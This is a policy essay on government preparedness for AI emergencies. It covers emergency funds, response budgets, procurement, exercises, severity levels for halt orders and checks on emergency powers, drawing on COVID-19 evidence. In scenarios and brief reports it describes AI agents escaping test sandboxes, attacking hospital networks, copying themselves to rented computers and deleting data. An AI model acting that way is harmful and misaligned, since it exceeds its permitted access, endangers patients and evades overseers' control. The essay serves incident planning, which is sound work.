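In a crisis, an agency may need money to bring in outside specialists and rent computers to test a suspect model. It can lose weeks if it must first ask a finance ministry or legislature. A contingency fund lets the agency get approval before the crisis, but the money can still arrive late if the release rules are badly written. Three epidemic funds had very different rules when COVID-19 spread in early 2020.

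### Three pandemic funds

| Fund | Size | Release rule | First money for COVID-19 | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund | $135 million appropriated by the end of 2019 | The health secretary declares an emergency or determines that a serious outbreak could occur | Release approved in late January 2020 | $105 million |
| WHO Contingency Fund for Emergencies | No fixed size; donors had given $137 million since 2015, much of it already spent | WHO confirms or grades an event, and a senior official approves the request | January 2020 | $8.9 million by early February; $12.9 million over the year |
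| World Bank Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility | Up to $425 million of insurance, with a limit of $196 million for a coronavirus | The outbreak meets fixed tests of duration, size, spread and growth | 24 April 2020, when the facility received its first insurance money | $196 million |

Congress created the American fund in 2018, after having to pass special legislation to pay for the responses to Ebola and Zika. An older emergency fund still existed in law but was empty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Another Coronavirus Emerges* (2020). The new fund had money and could be used without a declared emergency. The health secretary only had to determine that an outbreak had significant potential to occur and, if it did, to affect national security or Americans' health.

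That lower threshold allowed an early release of money. On 27 January the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) still described the immediate risk to the American public as low. Government Executive's *How Federal Agencies Are Responding to the New Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) reported that a day later the CDC was working with the White House budget office to draw on $105 million. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the money was for screening at ports of entry, laboratory work, public education and monitoring people evacuated from China. Other parts of the American response were still slow. Hospital and university laboratories had to wait until 29 February for permission to use their own tests, because of a rule that more money would not have removed.

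WHO's *2020 Annual report* (2021) lists increasingly large releases: $50,000, $250,000, $500,000 and $1 million in January, then another $7.1 million in early February. WHO calls its COVID-19 allocation "a drop in the ocean", but the early part paid for protective equipment when no other money was available for an immediate response.

### Why the World Bank's money came late

The World Bank launched its facility in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had shown how slowly donors raise money. Investors and insurers would pay if a large epidemic broke out, and the facility would pass the money to the poorest countries. For a coronavirus, World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these main conditions:

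- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases, and laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of them.
- At least 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the bank.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Cases were growing exponentially, according to an outside company's calculation.

The obstacles were probably the 12-week wait and the growth condition, not the death counts. China had reported more than 250 deaths by 1 February, and Iran more than 20 by the end of that month. But the wait, counted from 31 December, lasted until about 24 March. The outbreak first met the growth condition on 31 March, and the company needed data up to 13 April to establish this. It reported on 16 April, almost seven weeks after the end of February.

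The facility received $63 million on 24 April and the rest on 15 May, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. Its steering body divided the money among 64 countries on 27 April, but the last of it did not reach them until September.

The World Bank points out that its poorest members had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the outbreak met the conditions. That is a weak defence, because these countries were testing few people and containment money is most useful while cases are still rare. The facility's rules also barred spending on preparedness and spending in countries that had no cases but bordered one that did.

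Investors who stand to lose money want conditions that nobody can dispute, such as counts of deaths and cases. But these counts confirm an emergency only after it has done harm. Donors paid $107 million in premiums for a payout of $196 million, so the insurance was a reasonable deal for them. It could have helped with the later costs of a long crisis, but not in the first weeks. The facility also had a separate pool of cash, which its steering body could release at its own discretion. For Ebola outbreaks in 2018 and 2019, that cash was transferred within days of approval.

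### Rules for an AI emergency fund

Releasing money from an AI fund should therefore depend on an official's judgement, with limits on how much each official can release. WHO's emergency fund works this way. Under the current rules in WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies*, staff can request up to $50,000 for an event WHO has not yet graded for severity. For graded events, WHO aims to release up to $500,000 within 24 hours, and larger sums need approval from the head of its emergencies programme. In 2020, it met the 24-hour target for 90% of the smaller allocations. The lowest tier can fund investigations into whether there is an emergency. In May 2026, for example, WHO released $50,000 to investigate an undiagnosed respiratory illness, according to WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)*.

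An AI body could let its duty officer spend a small sum on checking a credible report, a senior official pay for a full investigation, and a minister approve anything larger. These decisions can rest on weaker evidence than a halt order, because a false alarm wastes only the money spent. The duty officer's spending still needs an annual limit. The body in the earlier example receives 1,000 alarming reports a year, so spending $50,000 on each would cost $50 million.

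Legislators can check the spending afterwards instead of approving it first. The U.S. Code's *Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund* (2020) requires reports to Congress every two weeks when the sums exceed $5 million.

Emergency funds are hard to refill. WHO treats allocations above $50,000 from its emergency fund as loans, which its emergency teams repay from later donations. Donors were keen to pay for the COVID-19 response, so 98% of the money allocated to it was repaid, compared with only 40% across all emergencies in 2020. That year, WHO also released $17 million from the fund to continue an Ebola response that had begun in 2018, more than it released for COVID-19. WHO's external auditor noted that this was outside the fund's purpose but accepted that the circumstances were exceptional.

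A poorly funded AI institute would face the same temptation to use emergency money for ordinary work. WHO's three-month limit on each allocation is a useful safeguard if officials enforce it. To refill the fund, a legislature could commit to a vote soon after each large release. Congress's first COVID-19 law put another $300 million into the American reserve fund, according to INGSA, a network for government science advice. Legislation could also let the government recover costs from a developer that caused the emergency, but only afterwards, since investigators may not know at first whose model is involved.

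The list of permitted purchases should be broad. WHO used $25 million from its fund's 2020 allocations, with about 74% going to contracted services and people and less than 10% to medical supplies. An AI fund limited to computing equipment would probably not cover the largest costs of a crisis.

### The US Cyber Response and Recovery Fund

The closest existing model is the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which Congress created in November 2021 for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* sets out how it works. Before CISA can draw on the fund, the Secretary of Homeland Security must declare that a significant cyber incident has occurred or is likely to occur imminently, and that other resources are probably insufficient. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it. CISA can then pay for analysts, searches for intruders, and replacement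 hardware or software, including for private organisations such as hospitals. It can also sign standby contracts with private incident responders before any declaration.

Most of these terms would suit an AI emergency. Covering imminent incidents avoids the World Bank's mistake of waiting for measured harm, and the standby contracts let work start sooner than money alone would. But the Secretary may not delegate the declaration, so the fund stays closed if the Secretary is unreachable. The law also covers only incidents involving information systems, so an AI agent attacking hospital networks could qualify, but a model that gives instructions for making a biological virus probably could not.

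CISA has little experience using the money. Congress provided $20 million a year from 2022 to 2026. The White House's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) records $80 million unspent at the end of September 2025, which equals the first four instalments. The budget estimated $20 million of spending commitments for the following year. There is therefore almost no evidence of how quickly the Secretary can make a declaration, although a large balance is not a sign of failure in an emergency fund. The powers expire in November 2028.

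Budget officials can add delays that are not in the law. In November 2022 the White House budget office barred CISA from using that year's instalment until five business days after the department submitted a plan for running the fund, according to OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2022). If the department had left the plan until a crisis, a four-day attack would have ended before the money was available. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* shows that the 2026 instalment has no such waiting period. An AI body should get any such plan approved as soon as its fund exists.

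It is unclear whether any AI safety institute or AI regulator has a comparable fund. A body can set aside part of its ordinary budget without announcing it, but the US centre has only $10 million a year, which leaves little to set aside. The centre might get help through CISA's fund in a cyberattack, but the secretary of another department would have to open that fund first.

### A budget for the first 14 days

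Suppose an agent built on a hosted model is attacking hospital networks, and the government halts the service. In the first week, the responsible body would need four things that an ordinary budget may not cover:

- Computing time, to run its own AI model on the logs and try to reproduce the fault.
- Outside investigators, to reconstruct what the agent did on the victims' networks. Reserve staff could do some of this work.
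- Secure hosting, meaning an isolated system where investigators can examine logs and malicious software without exposing patients' data or infecting other computers.
- Help for services that depend on the halted model. A hospital that uses it to write up patient notes may need technicians to connect a different model, or temporary staff to do the work by hand.

The prices and quantities below are illustrative assumptions, not quotations from suppliers.

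| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | 160 AI chips, day and night for 14 days, at $4 per chip per hour | $0.22 million |
| Outside investigators | 12 people working ten 12-hour shifts each, at $400 an hour | $0.58 million |
| Secure hosting | $60,000 to set up and $10,000 a day | $0.20 million |
| Help for affected services | 100 services at $30,000 each | $3.00 million |
| Margin for surprises | 25% of the above | $1.00 million |
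| Total | | $5.00 million |

The total is half of the US centre's annual budget, but three-fifths of the amount before the margin is for helping users. The investigation alone would cost about $1.2 million, including its share of the margin. A $500,000 limit for fast release, like WHO's, would cover roughly the first six days of the investigation, which gives a minister time to consider a larger sum.

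The total depends far more on the number of affected services than on the price of computing. If chips cost three times as much, the total would rise by about $0.5 million. If the halt affected 1,000 services instead of 100, the total would be almost $39 million. A narrow halt order therefore saves public money as well as reducing disruption. Whether a fund of this size is worth having depends on how often such emergencies happen.

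### Buying at speed

Money released within a day is of little use if the agency then needs months to award a contract. Most governments let officials buy without competitive bidding in an emergency. Britain did this for protective equipment in 2020 and wasted much of the money.

Ministers were pressing officials to deal with thousands of offers from would-be suppliers, so officials created a "High Priority Lane" for those referred by ministers, members of parliament and other official contacts. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that about one in ten suppliers in the lane won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred outside it. This alone does not prove favouritism, because the referred offers could have been better. But the auditors also found that officials had not always recorded who referred a supplier, and had put one company, PestFix, in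 the lane by mistake. Local Government Lawyer reported that, in a sample of 20 contracts, the auditors found some for which departments had not documented why they chose the supplier.

In 2021 the High Court found that the health secretary had broken the rules on publishing contract awards, according to Local Government Lawyer. In 2022 it ruled that the lane was unlawful, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 5 report*. The judge in that case thought the two suppliers concerned would probably have won their contracts anyway.

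The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry, reported in July 2026. Its *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) blames the lane on a lack of readiness "rather than ill-intention" and says that no government should repeat it. Almost £10 billion of the about £15 billion spent on protective equipment was wasted, counting all purchases and not just those from the lane. According to Courthouse News' *UK entered pandemic unprepared and wasted billions, Covid inquiry finds*, the inquiry found no corruption in ministers' and officials' final decisions on contracts but did find favourable treatment. In the inquiry's *Module 5 Report*, the chair, Baroness Hallett, concludes that buying quickly at great financial risk was still the right choice in that emergency, although better plans would have made it much cheaper.

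An AI body could avoid most of these problems by approving suppliers in advance against the same published criteria. It would need at least two companies for each service, because some potential suppliers have a stake in the developers. Amazon, for example, sells computing time but is also a major investor in Anthropic. An unknown company that offers help during the crisis should go through the same checks whether it writes to a public address or telephones a minister.

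The contracts can also fix prices in advance. Letting an official exceed the agreed price with a second signature is safer than banning it outright. In the 14-day budget, overpaying for chips would cost far less than a delay that let the attack continue.

Publication within a fixed period makes favouritism easier to detect. British rules required award notices within 30 days, but the government did not publish notices for £4.8 billion of contracts from April and May 2020 until June 2022, according to an analysis on the website of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Singapore allowed 72 days, and in *Compliance with 72-day Timeline for Publication of Notices of Award*, Wong told parliament that agencies had missed this deadline for less than 5% of the COVID-19 purchases it applied to. An AI body could publish the supplier and price on time while holding back technical details that would help an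 attacker. Similarly, the rules for CISA's fund require the Secretary to publish a declaration within 72 hours without naming the affected companies.

Someone also has to know how to use these arrangements at night or at a weekend. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reported that the inquiry wants a pool of officials trained in emergency buying, with annual refresher courses. The inquiry also found that Britain had never tested its emergency buying plans in a pandemic exercise. An AI body could test its own plans by asking staff, without warning on a Saturday evening, to rent 160 chips and timing how long they take to run the first program.

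## Rehearsing decisions before they are needed

Renting chips on a Saturday evening tests only one part of a response, but a larger exercise can test whether a warning reaches someone with the authority to act on it. Britain and the United States each held a national pandemic exercise in the four years before COVID-19. Both exposed serious faults, and officials had fixed few of them by the time the virus arrived.

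### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus ran from 18 to 20 October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health services, eight local emergency groups and six prisons. The exercise began in the seventh week of a simulated influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Most participants worked from their usual offices by email and telephone and prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre (Public Health England, *Exercise Cygnus Report*, 2020).

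The report on Exercise Cygnus, Britain's 2016 pandemic drill, found that nobody had an overview of the country's pandemic plans. Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed, and some organisations had no written plan and relied on what staff remembered from the 2009 pandemic. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could cope. The report concluded that preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

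The exercise produced 22 lessons. By June 2020, three years and eight months after the exercise, the government had fully addressed eight of them (36%), partly addressed six, and was still working on the other eight, according to an official analysis released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* gives a more favourable account, in which actions on all 22 recommendations "have been taken forward". Both accounts can be true, because "taken forward" can include work that has started but not finished.

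According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, a ministerial committee ordered a programme of improvements in February 2017 but never met again. The board running the programme did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for a no-deal Brexit. The inquiry doubts that these preparations were the only cause of the delay, since the programme had already missed its 2018 deadline. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from July 2018, said the board's existence had reassured him. The board did finish a draft emergency bill, which gave officials a starting point for Britain's coronavirus law in March 2020.

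A better scenario would not have been enough, because health officials failed to act even on what they learned from rehearsing a coronavirus outbreak. Exercise Alice, held eight months before Cygnus, simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease. It produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing on South Korea's response and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. Nobody was assigned to carry them out, and officials never completed the briefing or the quarantine work. The choice of scenario still mattered, because Alice involved only 50 confirmed cases and no British exercise had covered mass testing or lockdowns.

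### Crimson Contagion

From 13 to 16 August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran an exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, a new influenza virus had spread from China to Chicago and then across the country, and forecasters expected 586,000 American deaths.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) records widespread confusion about who was in charge. Federal plans named HHS as the lead agency, but some participants thought it led only the medical response and that FEMA, the disaster agency, led the rest. Both agencies sent briefings to the White House. HHS had no means of assigning tasks to other departments and little money to pay them, and extra funds from Congress could take more than two months. Officials agreed orally to let states redirect federal grants but did not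 confirm it in writing, so the states could not have spent the money.

The official who directed the exercise presented these findings on 9 December, 115 days after it ended. The United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case six weeks later. HHS and FEMA both said they had to respond to the real pandemic before they could act on the findings, according to GAO's *Biodefense*, a 2021 report from the federal government's auditor. Some faults, such as the shortage of American factories for protective equipment, would have taken years to fix, but the White House could have decided within days which agency was in charge.

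Federal agencies held 74 joint exercises on biological emergencies between 2009 and 2019, but they did not routinely examine the results together to find recurring faults. GAO made 16 recommendations to improve this, but later closed them all as no longer valid because a new national strategy in 2022 had abolished the committee and team meant to carry them out.

An AI body could reduce this risk by assigning each fault to a named post, with dates for fixing and retesting it. The UK inquiry recommends publishing the findings within three months of an exercise and, within six months of it, an action plan that lists who will do what. An AI body should fix simple faults, such as an outdated telephone number, within two weeks.

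### A procedure for the first hours

A short written procedure can settle the questions that confused the players in Crimson Contagion before a crisis begins. Severity levels are a good starting point because they link the facts of an incident to a decision-maker and a deadline. The levels below are an example for a regulator that already has the power to issue short halt orders.

| Level | Example | Who decides | Deadline once evidence is credible | Default if nobody decides |
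|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent leaves its permitted network but enters no outside system | Duty officer | 24 hours | Ask the developer to keep the test paused |
| 2 | An agent enters one outside company's systems | Senior official | 8 hours | Demand the logs and warn likely targets |
| 3 | An agent attacks several hospitals or other essential services | Head of the regulator | 4 hours | Suspend the accounts involved for 72 hours |
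| 4 | Lives are in danger, or the developer cannot control the system | Minister | 1 hour | Suspend the whole service for 72 hours |

The duty officer takes the default action if the deadline passes without a decision. For example, if credible evidence of a level 3 attack arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday and no one has made a decision by 10 p.m., the duty officer would suspend the accounts then instead of leaving the finding until Monday morning. The law has to give the duty officer that authority, because an internal procedure cannot create a legal power.

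When officials disagree about the level, they could use the higher one until the next review. Level 4 should need a second person's agreement, though, because stopping a whole service may endanger people who depend on it.

Each decision-maker also needs deputies. If an official answers the phone at night 80% of the time, and two deputies are just as easy to reach, at least one of the three will answer 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³). This assumes their absences are unrelated. If all three attend the same conference, the deputies add little, so at least one should work in another city.

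The duty officer keeps a decision log that records what officials knew at each point, what they chose, what they rejected and why. Everyone affected by a decision should receive the written entry at once, which would have solved the problem with the grants in Crimson Contagion. The log also helps the next shift take over, and reviewers can use it to work out how long each step took.

Press officers can draft public statements in advance, with blanks for the name of the service, the danger and what users should do. Players in Cygnus discussed mass burials and which patients the health service would treat, apparently without considering how the public would react. A halt order could also alarm patients whose hospital uses the model. The first statement should give the time of the next one and not name a culprit unless investigators have confirmed who is responsible.

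### Containing a system before anyone knows the cause

Finding out why an AI system failed can take weeks, and the right measure is hard to choose until the fault is understood. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a set of slides prepared for NIST, Brennen (2026) recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment that describes what to do with the system in the meantime. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies.

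For an assistant that writes patient notes, the plan might be to return to an earlier version and have a doctor check every note. For a hacking test, it might be to keep the test paused until someone outside the team confirms that the agents cannot escape again. Such a plan might have kept OpenAI from resuming its test the day before the attack on Hugging Face began, but only if the outside reviewer had found the remaining weakness.

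Brennen also lists nine topics for an incident response policy. Most concern who does what, but one is guidance on "surveillance vs. interdiction", the choice between watching an incident to learn more and stopping it immediately. Watching an agent for an hour may reveal which other systems it has entered, but it can keep harming victims during that time. A policy could therefore set a time limit and name the person who can approve the delay. Another topic is chain of custody, a record of who has handled each piece of evidence. Without that record, a company could argue in court that someone had altered the logs.

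The same slides cite a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which did not involve an attacker. The true percentage may be lower, because victims often keep attacks secret and the data predate today's agents. Even so, investigators who start by looking for a hacker may lose time when the cause is a fault.

### What governments have planned

China has the most formal system of levels and phases. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 puts AI security on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. The details are in a guide for providers of generative AI services, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued that September. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain, it sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. It also divides the work into four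 phases:

1. Prevention and preparedness
2. Monitoring and early warning
3. Response and rescue
4. Recovery and reconstruction

Chinese law already uses these phases for natural disasters and epidemics, so emergency officials do not have to learn a new system for AI. But the guide is not binding, and Zhang and colleagues find that current Chinese measures mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. The researchers want regulators to require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards for each threshold. They also suggest regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near-misses.

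Chinese regulators got some real practice in early 2026, when an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important data. Regulators then restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Restricting the organisations that run a system could also help with open-weight models.

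Under the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government is to add AI to existing incident response procedures. NIST is to do much of the work, including helping to add AI to standards, response frameworks and equipment such as "fly-away kits", the portable tools that responders take to an affected site. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation of NIST's approach at its May workshop, distinguishes attacks on AI systems, such as model theft, from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. NIST planned to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover the attacks and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

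Responders may not know at first which guidance applies, and some incidents fall under both, such as when a thief steals a model and then uses it against others. The two sets of guidance should therefore give the same instructions for the first hour. The slides also do not settle who would lead the federal response, which also confused the players in Crimson Contagion. The Commerce Department halted Fable 5 in June, while H.R. 9917 would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

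The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Andy Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A prime minister can settle disputes between departments that an institute cannot. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for fewer emergency planning bodies, centred on a single Cabinet-level committee, so the government should clarify how the AI committee relates to that structure. The AI committee could approve severity levels and deputies in advance, review unfinished repairs at every meeting, and leave COBR to manage a live emergency.

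### Exercises about AI

Organisers of AI exercises have published much less about failures than the organisers of Cygnus and Crimson Contagion did. In June 2024 CISA ran a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry discussed a security incident in an AI system. A second exercise that September, on financial services, had about 150 participants. CISA used both to write a playbook on sharing information about AI incidents, which it published in January 2025. NIST took its working definition of an attack on AI from that playbook.

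In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play exercise in which a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) while others are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. Brennen does not report who has played or which decisions they got wrong, so other organisations cannot learn from the results.

A discussion of this kind can reveal that two officials each expect the other to decide. Practical delays, such as a developer needing two days to export its logs, only show up when participants carry out the real procedures. Cygnus included some real procedures, since players had to reach each other by telephone and email, and so did Cyber Europe 2026, with requests to the EU reserve.

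### Decisions that cross borders

Suppose a model from an American developer attacks hospitals in Germany, and the attacker's account is in Brazil. An EU order to withdraw the model from the European market might leave the Brazilian account working. The American government could reach the developer directly, but it may not know about the attack. Officials need written criteria for alerting another government. A simple rule could require a duty officer to call a foreign counterpart within an hour if the other country has victims, hosts the computers involved, or is the only one able to stop the model. The call should not wait for a full investigation.

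*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding agreements on AI nearly impossible today, but that a crisis could briefly change this. It recommends that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements, with a fixed core and optional parts to suit the crisis. The paper's precedent is the ozone treaty amendment that phases down a group of refrigerants. An American-led draft was ready years before countries adopted the amendment in 2016.

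The agreements would include red lines, which are risks that governments agree in advance are unacceptable. Crossing one would activate a protocol, such as reporting the threat to other countries. Wilkinson and colleagues also want AI safety institutes to have formal, funded crisis mandates with preset triggers and democratic oversight.

Most of this would help more in the months after a crisis than on its first night. The paper acknowledges that talks among many countries are too slow for an emergency, so it also recommends private channels between decision-makers, similar to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and standing contacts between technical experts. Its evidence comes mainly from three past crises, which cannot show how often governments prepare an agreement and never use it.

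The paper uses COVID-19 as a warning. Governments disputed the origin of the virus and blamed each other, and WHO had no power to make them cooperate. An AI attack could start a more dangerous dispute, because a government might suspect that a rival had ordered it. Technical staff from both countries who already know each other could compare logs before ministers accuse anyone. They could practise by exchanging invented logs and timing how long they take to agree on the source of the simulated attack.

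### Keeping the procedure flexible

The main objection to writing all this down is that officials may follow the plan when it no longer fits. Britain's influenza-centred plan lends some support to this objection. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* describes the 2011 strategy behind it as too inflexible to adapt in 2020. Rehearsing one scenario repeatedly can increase the risk, because players learn the expected answer.

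A procedure can avoid much of this rigidity by fixing who decides and by when, but not which measure they choose. The decision-maker should be free to reject a default action at any time, with the reason recorded in the log. Exercise planners can vary the scenario so that the default is sometimes wrong. For example, suspending an account might fail because the agent has copied itself to rented computers, or shutting down a model might disable a hospital's emergency department. Some exercises should be false alarms, so that players also practise lifting an order.

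Planners could draw the scenario at random from a library such as the one Mengesha and colleagues built, and keep it secret from the players. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also recommends a "red team" of outside experts to challenge the design of each exercise with "what if" questions. After the Alice and Cygnus exercises, no one in the health department or Public Health England had asked how Britain might stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

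Even varied exercises cover only emergencies that somebody has imagined. The inquiry accepts that they also cost money and take ministers away from urgent work. A body with few staff could run a small exercise every three months and involve ministers once a year.

### A one-day exercise

The following exercise simulates a level 4 emergency in which an AI agent is disabling hospital systems. The players are the regulator's duty officer, lawyer and press officer, the minister and two deputies, the developer's on-call staff, a hospital and a foreign institute. Two timekeepers observe.

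| Start | Event | What the timekeepers measure | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | The hospital calls the published number | From the call until the duty officer sets a level | 15 minutes |
| 07:15 | The duty officer asks the developer for logs | From the request until readable logs arrive | 4 hours |
| 11:15 | Planners hand over a finished analysis and declare the minister unreachable | From the analysis until a deputy signs a decision | 1 hour |
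| 12:15 | The developer receives the order | From the order until an inspector confirms that a test copy of the model has stopped | 2 hours |
| 14:15 | Planners reveal that another copy is running abroad | From the news until officials revise the measure and reach the foreign institute | 1 hour |
| 15:15 | A journalist asks what is happening | From the question until an approved statement goes out | 30 minutes |
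| 15:45 | Players list the faults they found | Whether each fault has an owner, a deadline and a retest date | By 17:00 |

The developer should supply invented logs of a realistic size, so that no user's conversations leave the company. If the logs have not arrived by 11:15, the planners hand over the analysis anyway and the timekeepers keep the log clock running. The exercise leaves out the analysis itself, which would take about 32 hours in the faster version of the earlier time budget. Analysts can practise it separately.

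Suppose the logs take 7 hours, the decision 3 and the shutdown 5, for a total of 15 hours against a target of 7. In the four-day attack used earlier, the extra 8 hours would allow about 8% of the damage. The timekeepers' notes should show the reason for each delay. If the logs were late because the developer's named contact had left the company, naming a new contact and a deputy may be enough.

Within two weeks of a rehearsal, the body repeats the steps that missed their targets, preferably at night and without warning. It then replaces the guesses in its time budget with the measured times. Its public report should count a fault as fixed only after the step passes the retest, so that nobody can describe unfinished work as "taken forward".

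## Preventing misuse of emergency powers

Officials can misuse a fast halt order because they issue it before anyone else has examined the evidence. An exercise is unlikely to expose this, since the players assume that everyone is acting honestly. There are four main dangers:

- Use against an opponent: officials halt a model to punish a company that has defied the government, or to help its competitor.
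- Use beyond the stated purpose: officials use a power meant for catastrophes to deal with something else, such as political content they dislike.
- Refusal to give the power up: the danger passes, but the order or the conditions attached to it remain.
- Capture: the companies under regulation shape the regulator's rules and findings to suit themselves. A captured body may never issue an order that it should.

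The COVID-19 pandemic provides evidence on the first three. Governments around the world took emergency powers within weeks of each other, and several research teams recorded how governments used them.

### Emergency powers during COVID-19

By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared a state of emergency over COVID-19. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, tested whether the epidemic or the prospect of extra power better explained these decisions. They scored constitutions from 0 to 1 on how much power an emergency gives the executive, for example to dissolve parliament, censor the media or seize property. They separately scored how easily the executive could declare an emergency. They then followed each country day by day until it declared one.

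Governments were more likely to declare an emergency when doing so gave them more power. On any given day, an extra 0.1 on the score for how much power a declaration would give them more than doubled the odds of a declaration, while the ease of declaring made no measurable difference. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments behaved like "power-maximizers" and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. The claim about severity is too strong, because in their model countries with more infections were also more likely to declare an emergency.

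Governments can declare an emergency without abusing it. Bjørnskov and Voigt also counted 132 incidents in which governments arrested journalists, stopped them reporting or otherwise restricted the media. Governments that had declared an emergency were not significantly more likely to do this than those that had not. But among autocracies, 52% of those with generous emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those with limited ones.

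V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy, looked directly for abuses during the COVID-19 pandemic. It counted a lockdown as a violation only if the measure was indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt et al., 2021) reports the worst score each of 144 countries received between March 2020 and June 2021. Thirteen countries had no violations, 30 had minor ones, 57 had moderate ones and 44 had major ones. Democracies made up 35 of the 101 countries with moderate or major violations. The most common problem was major limits on the media, which occurred in 98 countries. This figure partly reflects censorship that existed before the pandemic, because the researchers also considered each country's general media environment.

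Some governments claimed that harsh measures were necessary to save lives. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) found no relationship between the violations V-Dem recorded and reported COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Governments that censor the media may also hide deaths, so the comparison could make their measures look more effective than they were.

Emergency powers can be misused in different ways. In an essay for WFD, a British foundation that supports democracy abroad, the legal scholar Joelle Grogan describes three cases from the Covid-19 pandemic. Hungary's government used its emergency powers to cut funding for local councils, which critics saw as an attack on those run by the opposition. Chile's government used emergency powers to curb protests that had begun before the pandemic, and Estonia's added measures from its political programme that were unrelated to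 the virus. Hungary's government also would not give its powers up. In June 2020 its parliament repealed the emergency law and, on the same day, passed another that let the government take similar powers again.

### Pessimistic and optimistic readings

Emergencies may damage democracy even when the original danger is real. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the usual risk in a given year were 4%, it would rise to 7%. The 2019 version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever*, put the increase at 59%. It compared emergencies to a fever, which can both be a symptom of an illness and make it worse. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a first step, so not all of the increase can be blamed on emergency powers.

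Democracies also declare unlawful emergencies. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali identified 115 unlawful emergencies among 853 declarations, and found that autocracies were more likely to violate their constitutions. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found the reverse during the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies. Constitutions that gave the executive more freedom increased the risk. Surprisingly, a stronger rule of law did too. One possible explanation is that democracies have stricter rules to break and independent courts that identify violations.

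*The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2020) gives the optimistic account of how well emergency powers were checked during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its survey of more than 100 countries found that courts, legislatures or regional governments had constrained the national response in 82% of them. Legislatures provided oversight in 68% of democracies but only 30% of autocracies. Courts checked whether governments had followed the correct procedure, weighed restrictions against rights, and sometimes ordered governments to do more against the virus.

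V-Dem's count of countries with major violations also fell, from 37 in the second quarter of 2020 to 19 a year later. In Lesotho, the High Court ruled in April 2020 that the prime minister had illegally shut down parliament the month before, and parliament resumed its sessions. But El Salvador's president defied three court rulings and in May 2021 orchestrated a purge of the judges. Edgell and colleagues found that 43 countries still had emergency measures with no time limit in December 2020.

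The two readings mostly describe different stages of the same events. Bjørnskov and Voigt point out that a top court hearing dozens of cases about government overreach shows both that the court is working and that the government keeps overreaching. The evidence fits the conclusion that many governments tried to take more power than they needed, and that independent courts and legislatures often limited how much they got.

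Governments would probably face fewer of these limits in an AI emergency. Ginsburg and Versteeg argue that governments were constrained in the pandemic because it moved slowly, information was spread across the country, and national leaders needed local governments to carry out their measures. They expect weaker constraints in a national security crisis. A halt order resembles a security crisis in all three respects, because the danger can develop within hours, a few officials and one developer hold the evidence, and the developer can carry out the order alone. Mayors could refuse to enforce a curfew, but they would have no role in halting an AI model. Legislators therefore have to write into law the checks that arose more naturally in 2020.

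### A power for whoever is in office

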